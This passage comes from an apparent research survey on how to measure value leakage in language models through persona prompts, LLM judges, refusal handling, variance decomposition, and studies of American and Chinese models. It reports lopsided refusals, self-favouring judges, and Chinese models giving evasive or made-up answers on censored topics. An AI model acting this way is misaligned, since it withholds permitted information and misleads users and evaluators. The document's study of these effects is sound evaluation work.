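Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well under all three country framings. The comparison between models therefore depends on the framing. Claude came second of the four when the user mentioned a country and last when the prompt asked for a prediction. GPT-5.4 led Claude by 0.012 when both played a person from the country and by 0.054 when both were asked for a prediction. All four models improved most on obvious differences such as religiosity and did worse on trust in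 institutions.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a template. Every prompt, including the one asking for a prediction, instructed the model to choose the option "that best matches your view" if it was unsure, which encourages it to answer from its own values. The 21,008 responses also amount to one for each combination of model, question, country and framing, so they can't be used to measure how much an individual answer varies by chance.

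Using both framings can help explain a disagreement between models. Suppose Model A gives wild animals a weight of 60 when it answers as a Kantian but 20 when it predicts what Kantian philosophers would say. A then seems able to predict the Kantian position but departs from it in the role, which suggests value leakage more than an error about Kant. If it gives 60 both times, it may be wrong about the Kantian position. A model's values can also change with the context where it is deployed, so the main test should use the same framing as the system people will use.

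### The endorsement experiment

Even asking a model for a short explanation can change the result of a comparison. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) borrowed a method from political science for measuring attitudes people may not want to state. Respondents read that a randomly chosen group supports a policy, then rate the policy. If the ratings depend on which group is named, they show how respondents regard that group.

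Chupilkin wrote two deliberately dull policies, one creating a shared digital customs platform and the other a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Each description ended with a statement that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. Four models rated the policies from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination of policy and supporter. They returned only a score in one condition, and a score with a justification of up to 100 words in the other. The table shows average ratings over both policies, and the last column is the average for the United States and the EU minus the average for China and Russia.

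| Model | Answer | US | EU | China | Russia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 41 |
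| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 | 20 |

When the models gave only numbers, the three American models marked down China and Russia and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, did not. A researcher who saw only these results would probably report an influence from the developer or its country. When the models also gave justifications, DeepSeek's gap grew to within the range of the American models', while Gemini's nearly halved. From these results, the same researcher would report that all four models share a tendency.

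The ratings also depended on the policy. Claude rated the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but its rating for Russia fell by a further 28 points on the cyber policy. Gemini already marked Russia down by 48.5 points on customs. In their justifications, the models tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility, while they raised concerns about surveillance and data security when the support was Chinese or Russian. DeepSeek wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives".

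It is unclear why the request had this effect. The prompt listed the score before the justification, so a model that kept to this order gave its number before writing any reasons. The instruction to justify the score may have been enough to change it. The second condition also required a structured data format, which could have affected the scores too. The experiment covered only two policies and one Chinese model, so it can't show how common such reversals are. But it shows that a difference between models can depend on the form of the question, so a comparison for value leakage should ask for answers both with and without reasons.

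### What a persona prompt changes

All of these designs assume that a persona prompt affects every model in much the same way. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of small open models, where each pair was a model before and after further training. Training strengthened some persona effects more than others. In 40 of 42 cases, using the pattern from one pair to predict another was less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every effect equally.

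Persona effects also depended on the prompt within a single model. After a change of wording, a pattern relearned from the new prompts predicted answers better than a rescaled version of the old pattern in all six pairs tested. Placing a single trait inside a full personal profile left only 2% to 10% of its effect in the models before training. A one-line Kantian prompt may therefore have a strong effect when tested alone but a weak one inside a company's long system prompt. Each persona needs several wordings, and a difference between two models may only mean that one reacts more strongly to the prompt.

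A model that responds more strongly to personas does not necessarily portray real groups more accurately. In six of eight comparisons with American survey data, the more responsive model matched the groups less well. Much of this disadvantage came from overconfident answers, and Zhou and colleagues nearly removed it by recalibrating the probabilities. Recalibration did not fix errors about which group was more likely to hold an opinion. The models got the direction of these differences right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on it 95% of the time.

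A persona prompt may also leave the model's own view largely untouched. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 15 historical personas, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity. Prompting alone made the model adopt the persona's identity every time. But the probe still scored false claims the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, close to other falsehoods. Even after training on 300 in-character answers, the model defended only 14% of these claims when told that many experts disagreed. A more intensive form of character training raised this to 62% and began to shift the probe's scores.

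These were factual claims, and the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Still, if moral roles work the same way, a model speaking as a Kantian can still readily access its own values. A researcher could challenge every answer with the same follow-up and record how the answer changes. If it moves towards the number the model gives without a persona, that suggests the model adopted the role only superficially.

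### Refusals

Models often refuse the questions that would reveal most about their values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, left out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. This excluded the two questions that respondents most often declined to answer, which asked where they placed themselves on the left–right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Refusals can also be lopsided. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict Kamala Harris's favourability ratings but predicted Donald Trump's.

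Dropping refusals from a study of bias can hide a difference in how a model treats two groups. For *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. The usual filter, which drops refusals, removes this difference. Putting the refusals back did not help, because most scoring methods rated a polite refusal as free of bias. With Llama as the judge, responses about North Koreans were rated biased 2.4 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.0 times as often when they were included. The filter also missed 20 refusals in a second set of prompts because they contained a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one.

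Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its scores, with a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer. For value leakage, this means reporting a refusal rate for every model and view. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds two checks: comparing only the questions answered under both conditions, and calculating how far the missing answers could change the result. Suppose Model A answers 80 of 100 Kantian prompts with an average of 50 and refuses the rest. Its average over all 100 could be anywhere from 40, if the missing answers were all 0, to 60, if they were all 100. If Model B answers every prompt and averages 45, we can't tell from the data which model gives animals more weight.

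### Scoring open answers

Scorers of open answers can mistake differences in style for differences in values. Two models may both rank animals well below people, one in a single line and the other after three paragraphs about a starving deer. A scorer who rates "concern for animals" will probably put the second higher. Ansari and colleagues found that, among answers to the same medical question, doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.3 places higher out of eight, even after controlling for which model wrote the answer. Prompts can limit this problem by fixing the length and format. Scorers can also answer narrow questions, such as whether the text says that Kantians owe duties to animals themselves.

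Scorers should not know which model wrote an answer. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on contested topics. When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four raters. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

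A judge that compares answers in pairs should see each pair in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with judges from four open model families, and 55% of the verdicts flipped with the order. Random error alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. The judge from Google's Gemma family flipped on 79% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time. Counting flipped pairs as ties removes this effect but also hides real differences, so the results should include the flip rate. Multiple-choice options should also be shown in several orders, as Merzlyakova and colleagues did.

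Models favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. In Ansari and colleagues' study, eight models ranked unlabelled answers from all eight. Each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.2 positions on average and by 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. The comparison with other judges is essential because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. It also detects bias in weak models such as Qwen 3.8 27B, which ranked its own answer above a rival's only 19% of the time but still placed it higher than the other judges did.

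Judges can also favor answers from other models in their own family, so excluding only the model under test is not enough. Awuni and colleagues' judges never scored text they had written themselves, but they gave answers from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since each word of text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge. In a comparison of values, a judge trained by A's developer may also treat A's values as neutral and flag only B's departures from them. EigenBench has the models in the panel judge one another, but a simpler design uses judges from developers with no model in the panel and checks a sample of their scores against human scorers. The model a judge was built from matters as much as its brand, so Composer 2 should not score answers from Kimi.

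## Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the view

Once every model has answered for every view, the researcher has a table of scores with a row for each view and a column for each model. Some of the variation in the scores comes from the views, as it should, and some comes from the models. A two-way analysis of variance measures how much comes from each. It also distinguishes a model that leans the same way on every view from a model that departs from the others on only one.

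### The calculation

Suppose three models rate how much weight each view gives to reducing wild animal suffering, and each score is the average of enough runs that noise no longer matters. Model A rates every view 10 points higher than B does, and C rates every view 10 points lower than B. We call the resulting scores the constant-tilt table.

| View | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
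| Utilitarian | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Kantian | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Confucian | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The analysis treats each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the view + effect of the model + interaction

The main effect of a view is its average minus the overall average, which gives +30, −10 and −20. The main effect of a model is its average minus the overall average, which gives +10, 0 and −10. The interaction is what remains in a cell after subtracting the overall average and both main effects, meaning a model's additional tilt on one particular view. Here every interaction is zero. For example, A's Kantian score is 40 − 10 + 10 = 40.

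To measure each source's contribution, the researcher squares its effects and adds them up over all nine cells. This gives 3 × (30² + 10² + 20²) = 4,200 for the views and 3 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 600 for the models. The total is 4,800, so the view explains 87.5% of the variation and the model 12.5%.

Now suppose the models agree on everything except the Confucian view, to which C gives a much higher weight than the other models do. Call this the single-departure table.

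| View | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kantian | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Confucian | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 40 |

The views have the same averages as before, so they again contribute 4,200 out of 4,800, or 87.5%. The models' averages now contribute 200, or 4.2%. The other 400, or 8.3%, is interaction. The largest part of the interaction, about 44%, comes from C's Confucian score, which is 13.3 points higher than the main effects predict.

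Reporting only the view's share would make the two tables look the same, although they suggest different explanations. In the constant-tilt table, C may simply tend to use low numbers, or its training may have left it with little concern for animals whichever view it speaks for. In the single-departure table, C uses the scale as the other models do for two of the views, so a general habit with numbers can't explain its Confucian score. Either C's training has affected its account of Confucianism, or the tradition is open to interpretation and C reads it differently from the others.

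The model's main effect is a poor measure of a departure like this one. One third of the disagreement that C's Confucian score creates appears in the main effect, and two thirds appears in the interaction. With ten views instead of three, only a tenth would appear in the main effect. A study that covers many views but reports only each model's average tilt could therefore miss a model that badly misrepresents one view. The main effect also makes A and B look slightly low, at −3.3 each, because the analysis measures every model against the panel's average, which may itself be wrong.

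A bias that all the models share equally across every view changes none of these shares. If every model added 15 points to every score, all the averages would rise by 15 points, with the overall average going from 40 to 55, and the effects would stay the same. A bias that the models share on only one view does change the shares, because the analysis counts the error as part of the difference between the views. If all three models in the constant-tilt table overstated the Kantian weight by 15 points, the view's share would fall slightly, to 86.2%.

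Noise can look like both a model effect and an interaction. Suppose the three models are identical, each cell holds a single answer, and answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance alone would contribute an average of 200 to the model effect and 400 to the interaction, the same amounts as in the single-departure table. With ten runs per cell, these would fall to 20 and 40. Researchers usually check for this with an F value, which compares the variation from a source with the variation expected from noise. If there is only noise, the F value should be near 1.

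### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3. Each model answered with each of four persona prompts (utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and with no persona, which the researchers call neutral, making 25 combinations of model and persona. The score for each combination measures how kind its answers are.

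The combinations judged one another's answers. Two answered the same question without being told that their answers would be judged. A third received a list of criteria for kindness, such as whether an answer considers everyone it might affect, but was not told which models had written the answers. It commented on each answer, then picked the better one or declared a tie. Each judge compared the pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

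Chang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. It describes each candidate j by a list of numbers, v_j, and what each judge i looks for by a list of weights, u_i. The larger the weighted sum u_i·v_j, the more likely judge i is to prefer j's answer. From this they calculated T_ij, the chance that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all 25. The final scores t satisfy

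t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

so a judge with a high score has more influence on everyone else's score. This assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues think that is probably true, but note that plainspoken models may not be better judges of plainspokenness.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona came out as the kindest combination. Chang and colleagues attributed 79% of the variance in the 25 scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. They used this formula, where T is the score and m is the model:

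Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var(E[T | m])

The last term takes the average of each model's five scores and measures how much these averages vary. This is the model's main effect, and it accounts for the 21%. The other term measures how much a model's five scores vary around that model's own average, then takes the mean over the models. Chang and colleagues call this the variance explained by the persona, but it also contains the interaction. To see why, write each score as μ + a_m + b_p + c_mp, where μ is the overall average, a_m the effect of the model, b_p the effect of the persona and c_mp the interaction. A model's own average is μ + a_m. Subtracting it leaves b_p + c_mp, and averaging the squares gives

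E[Var(T | m)] = average of b_p² + average of c_mp²

The formula would attribute 95.8% of the variation in the single-departure table to the view and 4.2% to the model. The view's share would include the 8.3% that exists only because C departs from the others. The error can be much larger. Suppose A gives the three views weights of 70, 30 and 20, B gives them 20, 70 and 30, and C gives them 30, 20 and 70. Every model and every view averages 40, so all the variation is interaction. The formula would attribute all of this variation to the view, even though the effect of each view depends entirely on the model. EigenBench's 21% can therefore understate the model's part. If 20 of the 79 percentage points were interaction, for example, the choice of model would contribute to 41% of the variance.

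The figures also measure kindness, not how accurately a model portrays the persona. A model that scores lower than another with the utilitarian persona may be portraying a utilitarian more accurately. The empathetic prompt asks for almost exactly what the judges reward, which probably increased the persona's share. A bias shared by all the candidates would also go undetected here, because adding the same amount to every candidate's v_j doesn't change any comparison between them.

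Some evidence suggests that the judges' verdicts are reasonable. Seven people, including some of the researchers, judged the kindness of answers from eight models with no persona. Their scores differed from the models' scores about as much as they did from one another's. The method also ranked 15 models on graduate-level science questions in roughly the right order without an answer key. Neither check covered personas, which can change how a judge applies the criteria. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged kindness while playing each of 20 historical figures, its judgments ranged along a spectrum from secular figures, such as Lenin and the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

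### How the choice of views changes the shares

If a researcher drops the utilitarian row from the constant-tilt table, the view's share falls from 87.5% to 27% and the model's share rises from 12.5% to 73%. No answer has changed, and A is still 20 points above C on each remaining view. The model's share rises because the Kantian and Confucian scores are close together, which leaves less variation between views. Researchers should therefore report differences in points alongside the shares.

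The same thing helps explain why the model seemed to make almost no difference in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD, and also tested them with no persona. They wrote each persona prompt in three ways and ran each version 50 times per model. In each run, the model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about its ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three models then rated the workday descriptions for the same symptoms without seeing the persona prompts. The table shows the percentage of variance from each source.

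| Source | Questionnaire | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Model | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The personas were very far apart, with average questionnaire scores of 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, compared with 14.7 for no persona. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, differences between personas make up about 93% of the variance across all four conditions, close to the reported figure. With only the moderate persona and no persona, weighted equally, they make up about 17%. Kantian and Confucian views on wild animals may well be closer together than low and high levels of ADHD, so the model could account for a much larger share of the variance in a comparison of moral views.

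The 0.3% also leaves out the interaction between model and persona, because the equation that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted has no term for it. When one model plays a particular persona differently from the others, most of the difference is counted under "everything else". Such differences occurred for the moderate persona, where questionnaire scores ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT OSS, and for the high persona, where Llama 3.3 had the lowest average, 25.8, and Gemini 3 Pro the highest, 31.3.

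Prompt wording is an even clearer example of how a main effect can hide such differences. One version described the persona's traits in ordinary text, and another gave them as ratings on a seven-point scale. Switching from text to ratings lowered the moderate persona's score from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. These changes partly cancel in the average, which helps explain why wording's share was only 0.5% even though one persona's score changed by six points.

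The model's share is also small because the persona prompts described the kind of traits the questionnaire measures. A model could answer much of the questionnaire by restating its instructions. The strict Kantian's prompt doesn't mention animals, so a model's answers about them can depend more on its own values.

The models differed more in longer conversations. In a second experiment, they talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Between the sixth and last turns, observers' ratings of the high persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude. Questionnaire scores hardly changed. The models may have stopped keeping to the persona, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may also have moved to topics that gave them fewer chances to show the traits.

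### How the choice of models changes the shares

Adding similar models to a panel makes the choice of model look less important. If we add two close relatives of B to the constant-tilt table, both with exactly B's scores, the model's share falls from 12.5% to 7.9%. The gap between A and C stays the same, but they are now a smaller part of the panel.

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested panels of different sizes and compositions. They simulated a social network on which AI agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. The personas came from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents. They ran the agents on five openly available models and rotated the models so that different ones played the same personas. They measured how many comments each agent received per post. The table shows how much of the variance the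 model and the persona each explained.

| Models in the network | Model (%) | Persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Three | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| Four | 31.7 | 5.6 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments and Mistral's Magistral-Small the fewest. In runs that differed only in which of the two played a persona, the persona averaged 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 with Magistral-Small.

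The persona's share is probably too high, if anything, because there were dozens of personas and a factor with many categories can fit random variation. Roytburg and Ippolito checked for this by fitting the analysis to part of the data and predicting the rest. In the networks with four models, the model still explained 32% of the variance. The persona explained −7%, meaning predictions based on it were less accurate than always guessing the average.

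It is less clear that adding models raised the model's share. All the four-model networks used the same four models and left out Google's Gemma, so composition changed along with size. Composition alone had a large effect in the two-model networks. Excluding all runs with Magistral-Small raised the model's share from 10.2% to 25.2%, and excluding those with GLM-4 lowered it to 2.3%.

The agents' choice of words also revealed which model had written a text. A simple classifier identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier chose among 5 models but 43 personas. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time for models and 2.3% for personas. The classifier was therefore about 5 times as accurate as chance for models and 14 times as accurate for personas, so the personas clearly affected the writing.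 However, the classifier still identified the model 90% of the time when the personas were absent from its training data.

These marks are developer imprints, but many have nothing to do with values. Typical phrases included "audit trail" for gpt-oss-20b and "neon lights" for Magistral-Small. Once Roytburg and Ippolito controlled for a post's wording and length, knowing the model added at most 1 percentage point to the explained variance in comment counts. The models apparently attracted different numbers of comments because of what they wrote. The analysis can't separate the effect of the opinions the agents expressed from the effect of their style.

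### How the choice of outcome changes the shares

A model's apparent leaning may depend on the measure. When Chang and colleagues scored eight models with no persona, Grok 4 came first for conservatism and last for deep ecology, a philosophy that gives nature value independent of human use, while Kimi K2 had the reverse rankings. Models' ratings of themselves also differed from ratings of their answers. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth when the models judged its answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

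Some studies measure how far a model's answers are from those of real people, which is closer to what a test of fidelity needs. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) asked three models to answer as 63 personas, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Each model rated how important God is in the persona's life, from 1 to 10, and did so 100 times per persona. The study compared these ratings with those of matching respondents to the World Values Survey, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for opposite extremes. It used Slovakia in place of Poland, which that round of the survey did not cover. The table shows the average distances.

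| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Bielik and Gemma came closest to the Chinese respondents, while Qwen was furthest from them. This produced a strong interaction between model and country (F = 26.4, compared with 56.5 for the model and 5.3 for the country). These F values correspond to roughly 28% of the variance for the model, 3% for the country and 26% for the interaction. The rest comes from differences between personas within a country. An analysis with main effects only would have missed almost half of the variance that depends on the model.

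Czolgowski and Iyasele warn against concluding that Bielik and Gemma understand Chinese respondents best. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, while answers in the other two countries were more spread out. Models tend to repeat similar answers, and this increases the distance less when people's answers are concentrated. If everyone in a country answers 1, a model that always answers 1 has a distance of 0. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, a model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 0.5, whatever that answer is. Distances for different countries are therefore hard to compare.

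This problem can't explain Qwen's result, because Qwen did worst in China, the country that should have been easiest to match. Its answers for Chinese personas were mostly 7 or 8, although the Chinese respondents averaged 2.8. But Qwen was also much smaller than the other two models, and the comparison uses only one question. Gemma's result needs checking as well. Czolgowski and Iyasele say it answered 7 for nearly every persona, but a constant 7 would put it at a distance of at least 0.47 from the Chinese respondents, not the reported 0.199.

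Using distance as the outcome can also hide a difference between models. If one model portrays Kantians as caring 20 points too much about animals and another portrays them as caring 20 points too little, an analysis of the distances would show no difference between the models, even though their answers are 40 points apart. Conversely, a model that adds the same amount to every answer may move closer to one group's true answers and further from another's, which would look like an interaction between model and view in the distances. Researchers should analyse the answers as well as the distances.

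The number of questions matters too. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had five models play one of three American political personas, from left to right, and comment on news items based on 450 policy dilemmas. Some prompts also included the user's political identity or opinion. Three judge models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The assigned persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance, depending on the model, far less than the 92% for ADHD personas.

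The persona, the user's identity and the user's opinion left between 58% and 66% of the variance in those results unexplained, which Fu and colleagues attribute to differences between individual dilemmas. A Kantian would similarly give very different scores on lying, promises and wild animals, so analysing all three topics together would shrink the shares of the variance due to the view and the model. To avoid this, a researcher can treat the question as a third factor or analyse each question separately.

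Fu and colleagues also measured how far the user's identity and opinion moved a response from the model's usual position. Playing a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variance in the size of these shifts, although it did influence the positions the model took.

Each model was analysed separately, so the results contain no main effect of the model. The persona explained 24.9% of the variance for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 11.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. The share could be higher for DeepSeek because it responded more strongly to its personas or because its answers varied less for other reasons.

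### Consistency and movement between roles

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring the variation directly instead of as a share. They had 15 models from six developers play 100 personas and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each persona answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. They calculated two quantities for each model from these answers.

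Moral robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers from the same persona to the same question, so a robust model gives nearly the same answer each time a persona repeats a question. Moral susceptibility measures how much answers differ between personas. For each question, the researchers averaged each persona's ten answers and took the standard deviation of these averages across the personas. They then averaged the result over the 30 questions.

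Robustness differed about 33-fold between models. Repeated answers typically varied by about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3. Differences between developers accounted for 96% of the variance in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary analysis of variance assumes that noise is the same for every model, so it would overstate the uncertainty about Claude's averages and understate it for DeepSeek's. The size of the gap also depends on the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature, and in the OpenAI models that they tested at several temperatures, differences in robustness shrank as the temperature rose.

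Susceptibility differed only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer explained 54% of the variance in susceptibility, but assigning the 15 models to the six developers at random would explain 36% on average, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Costa and colleagues conclude that susceptibility has no clear link to the developer. This fairly describes the evidence, but 15 models are too few to rule out a link.

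A difference in susceptibility is one form of interaction. If A's scores for the three views are 70, 30 and 20, and C's are 55, 35 and 30, both models average 40, but C's scores differ less between views. Two models with similar susceptibility can still portray the roles differently, since one model's scores could shift just as far between personas but in the wrong direction.

Neither quantity would detect a constant bias in a model's answers, because adding a point to every answer doesn't change how much repeated answers vary or how far apart the personas are. Without a persona, the models' answers can differ widely. On the questions about care and harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.0 and GPT-4o Mini 5.0, although their susceptibilities were fairly close, at 0.75 and 0.66. A researcher would have to compare the models' average answers for each persona to find out whether such a difference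 persists when they adopt one.

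## Observed differences between American and Chinese models

American and Chinese models differ most when the subject is the Chinese state, its critics or its territorial claims. The differences on other moral questions look much smaller, although fewer studies have measured them.

### Descriptions of political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. Six of the models were American, four were Chinese, and most of the rest came from Europe, Russia and Arab countries. The preprint came out in 2024, and the models date from that year or earlier.

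The researchers first asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in every official UN language that the model supports. They also tagged each person with political positions from a list of 61, such as support for human rights, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

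This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the first prompt doesn't reveal an interest in the model's attitude. But each model rated its own descriptions. If Model A scores a dissident higher than Model B does, A may have written a warmer description, or it may have given a higher score to an equally neutral one. Using a single outside judge for all the descriptions would have removed this ambiguity, but the judge could have added its own bias.

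Western models were more favourable than other models towards figures associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and peace. Chinese models were particularly critical of opponents of the Chinese government. The most obvious regional difference was between models from Arab countries and all the rest.

The study's most striking contrast is between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese group rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. Because the groups differ in both origin and language, this contrast can't show how much of the gap comes from the developers. For example, if American models gave a hypothetical activist 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Chinese, and Chinese models gave the same activist 0.65 in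 English and 0.45 in Chinese, the contrast would show a gap of 0.35. The gap between American and Chinese models answering in the same language would be smaller, at 0.15 in English and 0.25 in Chinese. A researcher could calculate the real figures from the published data, because four of the American models also answered in Chinese and all four Chinese models also answered in English.

The study's regional averages have a milder form of the same problem. They combine all the languages each model supports, and Chinese makes up a third of the model-language pairs in the Chinese group but only about an eighth in the Western group. The averages by language also depend on which models answered in each language. Chinese developers made four of the nine models that answered in Chinese, compared with four of the 19 that answered in English.

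Language seems to matter a great deal. Buyl and colleagues looked for the dimensions along which combinations of model and prompt language differed most. The largest accounted for 54.7% of the variance. It ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and roughly separated prompts in Western languages from those in other languages. The second, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11.3%.

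Models from the same country also differed when answering in the same language. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with central planning. Relative to other Chinese models, the two also took opposite sides on the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. A study comparing Grok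 with Qwen could therefore find a much smaller gap between the countries on social questions than one comparing Gemini with Wenxiaoyan.

*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, who thinks these effects may be fairly small in isolation but could have a substantial impact because so many people will use the models.

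### Questions that the Chinese government censors

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared the two groups in the same language. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese, and how often their responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer.

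| Model | Year tested | Refused (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32 | between 8 and 22 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10 | 8 |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 3 | 6 to 10 |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American model, but the two groups overlap on inaccuracy, with BaiChuan and ChatGLM falling within the American range. BaiChuan's low inaccuracy may partly reflect how rarely it answered. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals.

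Some of the inaccurate answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall. If a user asked a model to speak for a Chinese dissident, answers like these could do more harm than a refusal, because the user might not notice that anything was missing.

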